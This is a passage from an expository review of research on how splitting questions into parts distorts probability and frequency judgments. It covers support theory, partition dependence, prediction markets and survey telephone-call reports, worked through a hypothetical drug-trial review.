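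Naming possibilities separately raised their combined probability even when the answers had to total 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave 50% to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, while the second gave 69%. The second group also gave gastroenteritis a lower probability, 16% compared with 31%.

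The same researchers found a similar effect on a recommendation, which is closer to an evaluative leaf. They asked 148 medical students whether a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache should have a CT scan of the head. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. When the text gave only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended the scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. This is a single experiment with a modest effect, but it suggests that the problem also affects answers that aren't percentages.

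A question about a particular outcome may hint that the outcome is worth asking about, and a person could reasonably judge it more likely as a result. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that others were judging different outcomes. Tversky and Koehler had also removed the hint by assigning questions by chance. Each participant estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number, and the answers still totalled more than 100%. Hints therefore can't explain the whole effect, though they may well add to it when a reviewer knows that someone chose the leaf questions deliberately.

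Changing the response scale doesn't seem to reduce subadditivity much. *Medicine in words and numbers* (2007) reports it in all three of its cases that had several possible diagnoses, whether participants answered on a verbal scale, a numerical scale or a combination of both.

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied people who plan searches for missing hikers and hunters. They routinely assign a probability to each segment of the search area and another to the "rest of the world". Hill gave 32 planners a map and a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They had planned about 26 searches each on average. They first judged how likely the hunter was to be inside the search area and how likely he was to be outside it. Half then judged each of the area's five segments, and the other half judged each of five routes by which he could have left.

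The planners who judged the segments had put the chance that he was inside at 82%, but their answers for the five segments totalled 107%. Those who judged the routes had put the chance that he was outside at 19%, but their answers for the five routes totalled 72%. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total probability than the whole.

Hill then asked the original questions again. After considering the routes out, planners raised the chance that he was outside from 19% to 22%. After considering the segments, the other group raised the chance that he was inside from 81% to 85%. Only 11 of the 32 raised their answer. So thinking through the parts moved the overall judgment by three or four points, whereas adding up the parts would have moved it by 25 to 53. This gives an overseer a strong reason to distinguish leaf questions that prepare someone to answer the root question from leaf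 questions whose answers a rule adds together.

Rescaling the answers to total 100% makes them coherent, and some search software does this, but it does not undo the effect of splitting. Across Hill's two groups combined, the parts total 107% inside the area and 72% outside. Rescaled, they give a 60% chance that the hunter is inside, compared with about 80% when planners judged it directly. Splitting inflated the less likely outcome, that he is outside, by a much larger proportion, so rescaling shifts probability towards it. Because the hunter was fictional, nobody can say which figure is better.

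### What makes the gap larger

In experiments by Koehler and colleagues, evidence that fitted every possibility raised the judged probability of all of them, when it should have left them unchanged. The researchers told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a college student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants then judged the probability of each major in separate questions. All but seven gave answers that totalled more than 100%. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which are typical for social scientists, than when it was French literature or modern physics.

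Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. They suggest that people examine the alternatives less carefully when the possibility in front of them looks strong. In their model, the packed alternative to *A* keeps only a fraction *w* of the support that its components would have separately, and this fraction falls as the support for *A* rises:

*w* = 1 − *b* × *s*(*A*)

Suppose four majors are equally well supported and *b* is 0.05. If each has a support of 2, then *w* is 0.9, and the three alternatives to any one major have a combined support of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Each major gets a probability of 2/7.4 = 27%, for a total of 108%. If a more typical course raises the support of every major to 8, *w* falls to 0.6. The alternatives then have a combined support of 0.6 × 24 = 14.4, each major gets 8/22.4 = 36%, and the total is 143%.

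*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes an experiment that found the same effect with crime stories. The judged probabilities of guilt for five murder suspects had a higher total when the story incriminated all five more strongly. In the drug trial, a note that most patients had complained before leaving would fit nearly every explanation of the withdrawals. It could make each explanation seem more probable without favouring any of them, so giving reviewers more evidence may make their separate answers less coherent.

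Distraction also widens the gap, but only slightly. In *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011) had 167 people watch what four regular customers of an imaginary diner ordered over 50 days, each from a separate menu of eight items. While holding one, four, six or eight letters in memory, the participants then judged how likely a customer was to order each item. The eight answers for each menu should total 100%, but they totalled 262% with one letter and 272% with eight.

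The answers were surprisingly inaccurate even with almost no distraction. The average answer was about 33%, although even the most popular items made up only 20% of a customer's orders. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, but that explains little of the error, since rounding the true frequencies to the nearest step would give a total of 120%. The task was a simple estimate with a known answer, and participants had seen all the relevant data. Reducing distractions for reviewers would therefore evidently not have fixed the error.

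Asking for frequencies is more promising. Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged how often something happens than when they judged the probability of a single case. An overseer could ask how many out of 100 patients like the retired farmer would live for ten years, instead of asking how likely he is to live that long. Some error remains, as the question about couples and children shows, and Brenner and Koehler note that both experts and non-experts have given relative frequencies that add up to too much.

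### When naming components lowers the judgment

Support theory implies that naming components can only raise a judgment or leave it unchanged. Other experiments have found that naming them can lower it, which psychologists call superadditivity. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 first-year students short descriptions, one of which was of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three wordings describe the same event, since hating any type of pet satisfies each of them.

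Across the seven descriptions the researchers analysed, the average answer was 56% when the question named no example, 57% when it named a likely one, such as tarantulas, and 45% when it named an unlikely one, such as horses. With so few descriptions, the exact size of the drop depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. But they had found the same pattern before, when students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from a natural cause.

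In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues confirmed that naming typical examples has no effect on the probability estimate and naming atypical ones lowers it. Rottenstreich had earlier helped extend support theory, so the two sides of this dispute share a researcher. Sloman and colleagues argue that people interpret a category by its typical members. A question about death from "a disease" brings heart disease and cancer to mind, so naming them adds nothing. If the question names pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, people think about those instead, and the event seems less likely. Atypical examples can also raise the estimate if they are more probable than the ones they displace.

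Detail can lower a probability judgment for other reasons. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. Redden and Frederick argue that a longer description is harder to process and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (Biswas, Keller and Burman, 2012) found that as consumers imagined more reasons for a product to fail, they judged failure more likely at first, then less likely.

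Recent work suggests that some of these effects come from a minority of people. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, re-analyzed a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path to it, and showed that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. They then ran six preregistered experiments. In one that replicated the effect, people who mentioned the total probability when explaining their answers showed no effect, while the rest showed a strong one. The average therefore combined people who understood the task with people who didn't, and an overseer could look for the same difference by asking reviewers to explain their answers. A registered replication of a related effect, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), found it in some scenarios but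 not in others.

The rule that complementary answers sum to 100% has exceptions too. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found totals below 100% for pairs of complementary possibilities that both had little support. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015) describes an earlier experiment on conditional probabilities in which the totals for such pairs averaged about 92%. That article calls totals below 100% subadditive, whereas in support theory they are superadditive. Someone who knows almost nothing about either possibility may give both a low number.

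These findings are a serious problem for support theory's first inequality, but much less of a problem for the claim that matters most to decomposition, that separate probability judgments for the parts add up to too much. Most of the findings concern the wording of a single question about a whole event, and the differences are around ten percentage points or less. A decomposition asks about each part in a separate question. When there are more than two parts, the totals have repeatedly been too high, sometimes by more than 100 percentage points.

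### What each explanation predicts

Tversky and Koehler thought that unpacking works by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked and making the named ones more salient. The narrow-reading account of Sloman and colleagues predicts that a named example may replace a better one. In a third group of theories, based on mental sampling, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting how many fit. According to *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), anything that makes cases easier or harder to bring to mind will then change the judgment.

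*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) gives the most precise predictions. Suppose a person draws *N* mental samples of an event whose probability is *P*. Because a few samples are poor evidence, the person also adds α imaginary cases in which the event happens and α in which it doesn't. The average answer is then

(*N* × *P* + α) / (*N* + 2α)

This pulls every answer towards 50%. If *N* is 8 and α is 1, a reviewer who judges the whole question about the drug gives (8 × 0.4 + 1)/10 = 42%, which is close to the correct 40%. Judged separately, each of the four side effects gets (8 × 0.1 + 1)/10 = 18%, for a total of 72%. In general, the total for *M* parts exceeds the answer for the whole by

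(*M* − 1) × α / (*N* + 2α)

If the parts cover every possibility, so the whole is certain, the total exceeds 100% by (*M* − 2) × α / (*N* + 2α). This excess is zero for two parts and grows with every further part. In this model, a shortage of samples alone explains why complementary answers sum to about 100% and why the totals for longer lists exceed 100% by more.

| Explanation | Naming typical components | Naming atypical, improbable components | Judging many parts separately |
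|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding and salience | No change or higher | No change or higher | Total too high |
| Narrow reading | No change | Lower | No clear prediction |
| Mental sampling | Depends on which cases come to mind | Depends on which cases come to mind | Total too high, by a fixed amount for each extra part |

None of the three explanations fits all the evidence. The reminding explanation fits the hung jury result but not the horses result. Hadjichristidis and colleagues also had some students memorise words such as "horses" or "tarantulas" before they answered the packed question. This made the examples easy to recall without making them part of the question, and the average stayed at 55% in both groups. The examples a question names seem to matter more than the ones people are reminded of.

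Mental sampling has trouble explaining the enhancement effect. In the formula, the total depends only on the number of parts, the number of samples and α, so a more typical college course should not change it unless it also leads people to draw fewer samples. The size of the errors is also hard to explain. If α is 1, the physicians in Tel Aviv must have drawn about one sample each to reach 164%, and the diner participants fewer than two per judgment to reach 262%. It's hard to believe that an experienced physician thinks of only one patient, so there is probably another cause, such as the neglect of unnamed alternatives. Hill's search planners provide a weaker test. Both groups judged five parts, so the model predicts the same excess for both. The excesses were 25 and 52 points, but with only 32 planners the difference was not statistically significant.

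*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, is perhaps the best direct test of the psychological mechanisms. They compared questions that named similar examples, such as a business trip to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", with questions that named diverse ones, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. People gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse, by about five percentage points in the two experiments that used a range of topics.

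One possible reason is that people who read about three cities in Eastern Europe think the question is only about Eastern Europe. The researchers checked this by asking other participants which further examples would count. The two groups interpreted the category differently for three of the 12 topics, but the effect was about as large for the other nine. Another possible reason is that diverse examples bring more of the category to mind. In a preregistered experiment with 494 participants, people who had read diverse examples then listed items from slightly more subcategories (2.99 against 2.76 on average), but this difference did not explain their higher probability judgments.

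In the last experiment, participants had almost nothing to recall or misunderstand. A person holds every ticket numbered above 50 in a lottery of 100 tickets, so the chance of winning is exactly one half. Participants still rated a win as more probable when the question mentioned tickets 57, 74 and 89 "or any other" than when it mentioned 70, 72 and 74. The difference was small (0.3 points on a six-point scale), but it means an overseer can't rule out an effect of the examples just by checking that reviewers understand the question.

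### Which judgment is nearer the truth

When separately judged parts cover every possibility, their total is a test of accuracy. The retired farmer's true chances must sum to 100%, so the physicians' four average answers were too high by an average of 16 points. Redelmeier and colleagues also compared these answers with published frequencies and found that all four groups had overestimated. The diner experiment, in which the researchers set the frequencies themselves, leads to the same conclusion. In both cases, the individual leaf answers were wrong, and adding several of them would have made the error larger.

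Comparing a packed description with an unpacked one is less informative. If people judge natural causes at 70% and "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" at 75%, at least one answer is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) found that greater coherence tends to go with greater accuracy, both between groups and across individuals. They explain this by mental sampling, since a person who draws more samples should be both more coherent and more accurate. Coherence can therefore help identify good judges, but it can't be used to choose between two wordings of a question.

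Settling whether unpacking improves accuracy requires comparing people's judgments with actual outcomes. In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own spending over periods such as a week, a weekend or a vacation, and later to report what they had actually spent. People were estimating a quantity rather than a probability, but the manipulation was the same. In all four studies, people who unpacked their expenses in detail predicted higher spending. This removed the bias when predictions made without unpacking were too low, as they were for an upcoming week, but made predictions too high when they would otherwise have been about right.

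Unpacking affects time estimates in a similar way. People usually underestimate how long a task will take, and Kruger and Evans (2004) found that listing the steps leads to longer estimates. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, describes this as a way to reduce the underestimation. But Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, found that whether listing steps lengthens or shortens estimates depends on how typical those steps are, as it does for probabilities.

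Whether unpacking helps therefore depends on an error that the overseer usually can't see. If the packed answer is too low by *d* and unpacking raises it by *u*, the new answer is closer to the truth only if *u* is less than twice *d*. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that the drug caused the extra withdrawals, and reviewers answer 50% when the question names no side effects. Naming some would make their answer more accurate if it rose to 65%, but less accurate if it rose to 75%. If they had already answered 60% or more, any increase would make them less accurate.

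For that reason, it's safer to unpack both sides of a question than only one. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For the drug, this would mean listing rival explanations, such as chance, the illness itself or the burden of clinic visits, alongside the side effects. Hill suggests having half of a search team consider the segments inside the search area while the other half considers how the lost person could have left it. He warns against having everyone start with the ways out, because the team might then abandon the original area too soon, when searchers often miss a lost person on the first pass.

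## How the list of answer options shifts probability

Listing rival explanations next to the drug's side effects treats both sides alike, but the longer list can itself change the answers. People who divide 100% among several options tend to start near equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. An explanation therefore gets a higher probability as one of three options than as one of ten. Psychologists call this partition dependence because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities.

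Partition dependence is easy to confuse with unpacking, in which the event still gets a single probability. Partition dependence comes from the number of options that each get their own probability, so it can distort answers even when the options are number ranges, which don't remind people of possibilities they had overlooked.

As with unpacking, the evidence is relevant mainly to estimate leaves and the answering premise. The probabilities people assign to a list of options normally total 100%, so checking them for coherence won't reveal the error.

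### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants said how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. Another group saw a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so they should have counted those cases under "all other problems".

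Laypeople who saw the full tree put about 8 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under the three branches that the pruned tree lacked. Those who saw the pruned tree should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They assigned most of the missing cases to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still increased the category by only about half as much as they should have.

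The researchers also found that people judged a branch more important when the tree split it into two. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Fischhoff and colleagues explained the pruning result by availability: people overlook causes they can't see or easily recall. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that availability can't be the whole explanation. They asked people how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would next top the *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single option did not raise its probability, presumably because people had already thought of them, but the total rose when each school was listed as a separate option.

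### A simple model of equal shares

The idea fits in one line. Let *b* be the probability a person actually believes, *n* the number of options and *w* the pull of equal shares, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The judged probability of one option is then

*p* = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × *b*

Suppose a reviewer believes that an explanation has a 10% chance of being right, and *w* is 0.4. With two options, the reviewer answers 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 26%. The answer falls to 14% with five options, 10% with ten, and 8% with 20. The ten-option answer matches the belief only because an equal share is also 10%. If an event covers *k* of the *n* options, its share is *k*/*n* instead of 1/*n*.

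This simplifies the published models. The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, for example, is also a weighted mixture, but it combines an equal-shares term with the support a person sees for the event. A single *w* also doesn't always fit. When the junior doctors at Stanford received a longer list of diagnoses, the probability of everything other than the two diagnoses that appeared on both lists rose by 19 points, which implies a *w* of about 0.57, while the probability of gastroenteritis fell by 15 points, which implies 0.9.

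### How strong the pull is

A question's wording can shift probability estimates without listing any options. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked University of Chicago undergraduates how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. The median answer was 30%. When they asked how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, the median was 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

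To test whether wording that suggests counting days makes every event seem less likely, the researchers asked about the chance that the week's warmest day would fall on a weekday. Counting days gives 5/7, or 71%, which is higher than one half. This wording raised the average answer from 61% to 72%.

Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise the formal analysis of decisions, to estimate how many members the society would have in five years. They assigned probabilities to five listed ranges. For half of them, one range was "more than 1,000". For the rest, four of the five ranges covered those same numbers. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second, according to a chapter by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb in Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005).

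In another study, business students judged where two stock indices, the familiar NASDAQ and the unfamiliar Jakarta index, would stand at the end of the year. Two lists of four ranges were used. One had a single range for values of 4,000 or below, and the other split those values into three ranges. The last digit of each student's phone number decided which index went with which list.

Dividing the gap between two answers by the gap between the two equal shares gives a rough estimate of *w*. The table includes a recent replication of the question about Sunday.

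| Event | Equal shares | Median answers | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day (2003) | 50% and 14% | 30% and 15% | 0.42 |
| Sunday is the hottest day (replication) | 50% and 14% | 24% and 15% | 0.25 |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 80% and 20% | 27% and 12% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 75% and 25% | 50% and 25% | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 1.00 |

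In their replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) gave 603 Americans five of the original probability questions and a bet. The effects were generally weaker than in the original study. The weekday question again shifted answers, with medians of 60% and 71%, but a question about which Dow Jones stock would rise most produced no significant difference.

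Participants chose between $10 for certain and a bet that paid $50 if a particular stock rose more than the other 29 in the index. In 2003, 23% chose the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested 30. The effect disappeared in the replication, where the figures were 21% and 24%. However, Fox and Rottenstreich had paid some participants according to their choices, and Ding and Feldman did not. The evidence that wording alone can suggest a partition is therefore decent for stated probabilities and weak for choices.

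Equal shares are sometimes a good guide. Without a forecast, one in seven is about right for Sunday, so the wording that suggested seven days gave the more accurate answer. In another question, people read part of a lukewarm recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged her chances at a company that would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. In the replication, the median was 70% with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 50% with the wording that suggested a one-in-ten chance. Both answers look far too high, but the second is closer to the 10% of applicants who would get an offer. The pull toward equal shares makes answers less accurate when the options are far from equally likely, and someone who writes a list of explanations usually has no reason to think they are equally likely.

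### Hints from the list

A detailed list may hint at which outcomes are realistic, as a separate question about one outcome may. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb accept that this may contribute to the effect but doubt that it explains it. The business students could see that they had been assigned lists by their own phone numbers. For the Jakarta index, the median answer was exactly 25% for each range, which is odd if the students thought the list was meant to inform them.

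The list of categories seems to affect people's answers even when they are told that the categories are arbitrary. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an experiment in which participants divided financial aid among students from families in six income ranges. Participants read that the ranges were arbitrary and that any of them could receive 0% or 100% of the aid. Families earning up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when they were split across five of the six ranges, but 48% when a single range covered them all.

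That task was a judgment of fairness, so equal shares can affect evaluative leaves too. They can also affect the weights in a recombination rule. The same chapter reports that business students comparing jobs gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. When the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and personal job security, the two parts received weights of 0.20 and 0.24, for a total of 0.44.

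### Markets with money at stake

Markets should be a hard test for partition dependence. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, so a claim's price reflects how likely they think the event is. If a longer list makes some claims too expensive, a trader who notices can profit by selling them, which should push the prices back down.

Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer examined four sets of market data in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013). The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, says that 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather events in the first experiment. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four ranges, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another.

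For one event, the temperature in Münster, traders who saw two separate ranges priced "20 to 23.9 degrees" at 0.354 and "24 or above" at 0.496, or 0.85 in total. Traders who saw a single range of 20 degrees or above priced it at 0.707. On average, separating two ranges raised their combined price by 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance. Each group had three options, so the equal share of the two ranges was two-thirds when separate and one-third when merged. If prices behave like judged probabilities, the gaps imply a *w* of about 0.45, 0.69 and 0.80. The error evidently persisted even though traders had the opportunity to profit.

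The effect also persisted in a game that lasted several weeks, in which 456 players traded claims on basketball and football results. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* gives the example of the Miami Heat: some players saw the separate ranges "4–7 wins" and "8–11 wins", while others saw the merged range "4–11 wins". Players' own probability judgments for the separate ranges typically added up to more than those for the merged range, by 0.20 in basketball and 0.15 in football.

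The other two datasets came from real markets. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities. In horse races from 1992 to 2001, with 6.3 million starts, bettors rated long shots more highly when fewer horses ran. This fits the model, since an equal share is 20% in a race with 5 horses and 9% in a race with 11. Nobody randomly assigned the lists in these markets, so they are weaker evidence on their own. Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a special explanation might account for any one of the four datasets, but argue that only theirs accounts for all four.

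### Adding "other" and asking experts

An incomplete list needs an "other" option to meet the division premise, because without one reviewers can't give any probability to explanations the list leaves out. But people in the fault-tree experiment had this option and still gave it far too little probability. In the model, "other" counts as one option whether it stands for two explanations or 20.

A pull towards equal shares can't explain all of the neglect. The pruned tree had four branches, so an equal share was 25 cases. Laypeople put only 14 under "all other problems", although their answers to the full tree implied 47. A pull towards 25 couldn't have lowered 47 to 14, so people must also have failed to think of what was missing, as Fischhoff and colleagues suggested. Answers can therefore be inaccurate even when an "other" option makes the list formally complete.

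The partition still affects answers when people can express uncertainty, according to two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. People without special training gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, so someone who knew nothing could have answered "between 0% and 100%" rather than giving each option an equal share.

Expertise reduces partition dependence more. The clearest comparison is between the two stock indices, because the same students judged both. They rated their knowledge at 0 out of 10 for the Jakarta index and 7 for the NASDAQ, and the implied *w* was 1 for the Jakarta index and 0.5 for the NASDAQ. In an experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2004), participants watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each had appeared. Those who had seen more repetitions, at a slower pace, still showed some partition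 dependence, but much less.

Knowledge of the subject, rather than of probability, seems to help. The list of options still affected the business students, who had studied probability theory and decision trees, and the members of the Decision Analysis Society, who specialised in this kind of judgment. For the drug trial, this favours reviewers who know why patients leave trials over those who are good with numbers, though even the mechanics neglected what the tree left out.

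### Which explanation accounts for the withdrawals?

Suppose the question at a leaf is which explanation best accounts for the extra withdrawals, and reviewers divide 100% among the options. They all correctly believe there is a 60% chance that the drug was responsible, and *w* is 0.4. The model gives the following totals for the drug.

| Options | Equal share for the drug | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
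| The drug; something else | 1/2 | 56% |
| The drug; chance; the illness; clinic visits; other | 1/5 | 44% |
| Nausea; dizziness; headaches; another side effect; not the drug | 4/5 | 68% |

The second list puts the drug below the "more likely than not" threshold and the other two put it above, although the reviewers' beliefs never change. (A list on which reviewers tick every explanation that applies works differently, because the options don't compete for a fixed total.)

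Under the model, a simple precaution for a 50% threshold is to give each side the same number of options, such as four side effects and four rival explanations. The drug's equal share is then one half, so the pull moves answers towards 50% but not past it. The pull therefore can't change the verdict, though it still distorts the probability. This precaution doesn't work for other thresholds. If the rule required 58%, even the balanced first list in the table would give the wrong result.

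Fox, Bardolet and Lieb recommend dividing the same possibilities in several ways and trying to reconcile the answers. They also suggest measuring the bias and subtracting it. Between the second and third lists, the drug's judged probability differs by 24 points and its equal share by 60, so the weight on the equal share, *w*, is 24/60 = 0.4. Removing the equal share's effect from the answer to the second list gives (0.44 − 0.4 × 0.20)/0.6 = 60%, which matches the reviewers' actual belief. The overseer would give each list to a random half of the panel.

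The correction depends on the accuracy of the model, and it assumes that both halves of the panel have the same beliefs and feel the same pull. It also can't recover an explanation that nobody considered. Reviewers could suggest explanations before anyone writes the list, which would at least leave fewer of them under "other".

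## Counting by subcategory in surveys

Counts are easier to check than the probability of a single event, because diaries, telephone bills and court files show how often something happened. Survey researchers have used such records to test whether splitting a question about frequency makes the answers more accurate or merely larger.

In survey research, decomposition means asking how often something happened in each of several subcategories and adding up the answers. Instead of asking how often people ate at a restaurant, an interviewer asks about fast-food restaurants, Italian restaurants, Chinese restaurants and so on. According to *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports* (Belli, Schwarz and colleagues, 2000), this reliably produces higher totals than a single question does. Questionnaire designers have usually taken the increase as an improvement, because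 they assume that people's main problem is forgetting.

If the subcategories cover everything and don't overlap, only the answering premise is in doubt, as with an exact formula for a quantity. Overlap is easy to miss. For example, if a reviewer adds up the withdrawals from a drug trial for each side effect, a patient who left because of both nausea and dizziness is counted twice. The leaf is a check of fact when people count the cases one by one and an estimate when they don't, and much of the evidence depends on which they do.

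### Two explanations for the higher total

Splitting a question into subcategories may help people remember. Someone who has forgotten a meal may recall it when the interviewer mentions Chinese restaurants. People also tend to count events when there are few and estimate when there are many. Since each subcategory contains fewer events than the whole, asking about subcategories may encourage counting.

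The rival explanation is that the higher total comes from poor memory. Fiedler and Armbruster (1994) showed people a series of shapes and then asked how many of each they had seen. People who answered separately about triangles pointing up and triangles pointing down reported more triangles in total than people who answered about all triangles at once. Psychologists call this increase a category-split effect. Fiedler and Armbruster argued that as people lose information, their estimates drift towards an average, so they underestimate large categories and overestimate small ones. The estimates for the small categories then add up to too much.

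In *Judging a Group by Sampling Members*, Hofmann and Windschitl (2008) showed the drift in an experiment with 67 students. The students read the opinions of 27 members of an imaginary committee, one at a time on a screen. Fifteen members supported a proposal to raise park fees for church groups and 12 opposed it. For some students, all 12 opponents belonged to one church, while for the rest they were split five, four and three among three churches. The students then recalled how many members of each church they had seen.

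Students who had seen a single group of opponents remembered 11.6 on average, close to the true number. Those who had seen three groups remembered 5.9, 5.4 and 4.7, for a total of 16.1. They remembered only 12.1 supporters, so they recalled the minority as the majority. Their estimates for the three small groups were about halfway between the true size and 6.75, the average size of all four groups. A second study with 78 students gave similar totals of 11.9 opponents for one group and 15.7 for three. In both studies, students who had seen three groups also rated the committee's overall opinion as closer to the opponents' view.

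Drift towards the average of the listed categories can't explain every inflated total. If someone's answers for six months all move towards the average of those six months, the increases and decreases cancel and the total stays the same. To produce a total that is too high, the answers must move towards a number from somewhere else, such as a general sense of what a normal answer would be. Let *T* be the true total, *m* that number and *r* the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The answer to a single question is then

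(1 − *r*) × *T* + *r* × *m*

and the sum of the answers to *k* narrower questions is

(1 − *r*) × *T* + *k* × *r* × *m*

Suppose the patients in the drug trial reported 60 headaches over six months, *m* is 30 and *r* is 0.5. A reviewer who estimates the total from memory says 45, which is 25% too low. A reviewer who estimates each month separately gets a total of 120, twice the true number. Estimating each of the 12 half-months separately gives 210. Each extra part adds 15 headaches to the total, much as each extra part adds a fixed amount when probabilities are judged separately in the mental sampling model.

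### Checks against diaries and telephone bills

Both explanations predict a higher total, so only a record of the true count can distinguish between them. Belli and colleagues regard an experiment by Menon (1997) as the best evidence that splitting helps. Participants kept a week-long diary of three things they did at regular intervals, such as washing their hair, and three they did irregularly, such as drinking from a water fountain. They then answered either whole or split questions about the same week.

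Splitting made the answers more accurate for the irregular behaviours but not for the regular ones. People who wash their hair every other day can work out the answer from the rate, and asking them to recall each occasion only gets in the way, because the occasions are so alike. No such rate exists for a water fountain, so recalling the occasions is the better method. Menon also found that people overestimated the irregular behaviours when they answered a single question, and that splitting reduced their answers. This is the opposite of a category-split effect. (Keeping a diary may have made the occasions easier to remember than they would normally be.)

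Belli and colleagues tested a more ordinary case. They asked employees of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center how many telephone calls they had made from work, and compared the answers with billing records. Some employees answered one question about the last six months of 1995. Others answered six questions, one for each month, or 12 questions about calls to particular cities and regions. Other groups answered about the previous working week, either as a whole or by morning and afternoon. The table covers the employees whose records the researchers could find.

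| Calls and period | Question | Average reported | Average recorded | Error in the average | Typical individual miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance, six months | Single | 72 | 82 | −12% | 35 |
| Long-distance, six months | By month | 68 | 37 | +82% | 41 |
| Long-distance, six months | By city | 184 | 85 | +116% | 125 |
| Local, six months | Single | 70 | 88 | −21% | 48 |
| Local, six months | By month | 209 | 72 | +189% | 154 |
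| Long-distance, one week | Single | 8.7 | 3.7 | +135% | 6.4 |
| Long-distance, one week | By half-day | 9.8 | 2.4 | +308% | 8.4 |

The single questions about six months gave totals somewhat too low, and all the split questions gave totals much too high. Splitting also increased the typical individual error in every comparison, so it made people less accurate, not just more likely to overestimate. Splitting by city reduced accuracy more than splitting by month, although a city should be the better memory cue. The list of cities had twice as many parts as the list of months, which fits the formula. Belli and colleagues also suggest that a few calls may come to mind so easily that people infer there were many more.

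The evidence for these differences is limited. Only 87 employees answered and 68 had usable records, which left 11 to 15 people in each group. Many individual comparisons were not statistically significant. The contrast between −12% and +82% is particularly weak evidence, because the two groups reported almost the same number of calls. The percentages differ because the employees who answered by month happened to have made fewer than half as many calls as the other group. The comparisons by city and for local calls are more convincing, since the groups had made similar numbers of calls but reported very different numbers.

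The single questions also show the effect of category size, since a week is a smaller category than six months. Employees asked about one week reported more than twice as many long-distance calls as they had made, whereas those asked about six months reported slightly too few. Forgetting therefore can't be the main problem over short periods, and a designer who splits a question about last week to help people remember may enlarge an answer that is already too high.

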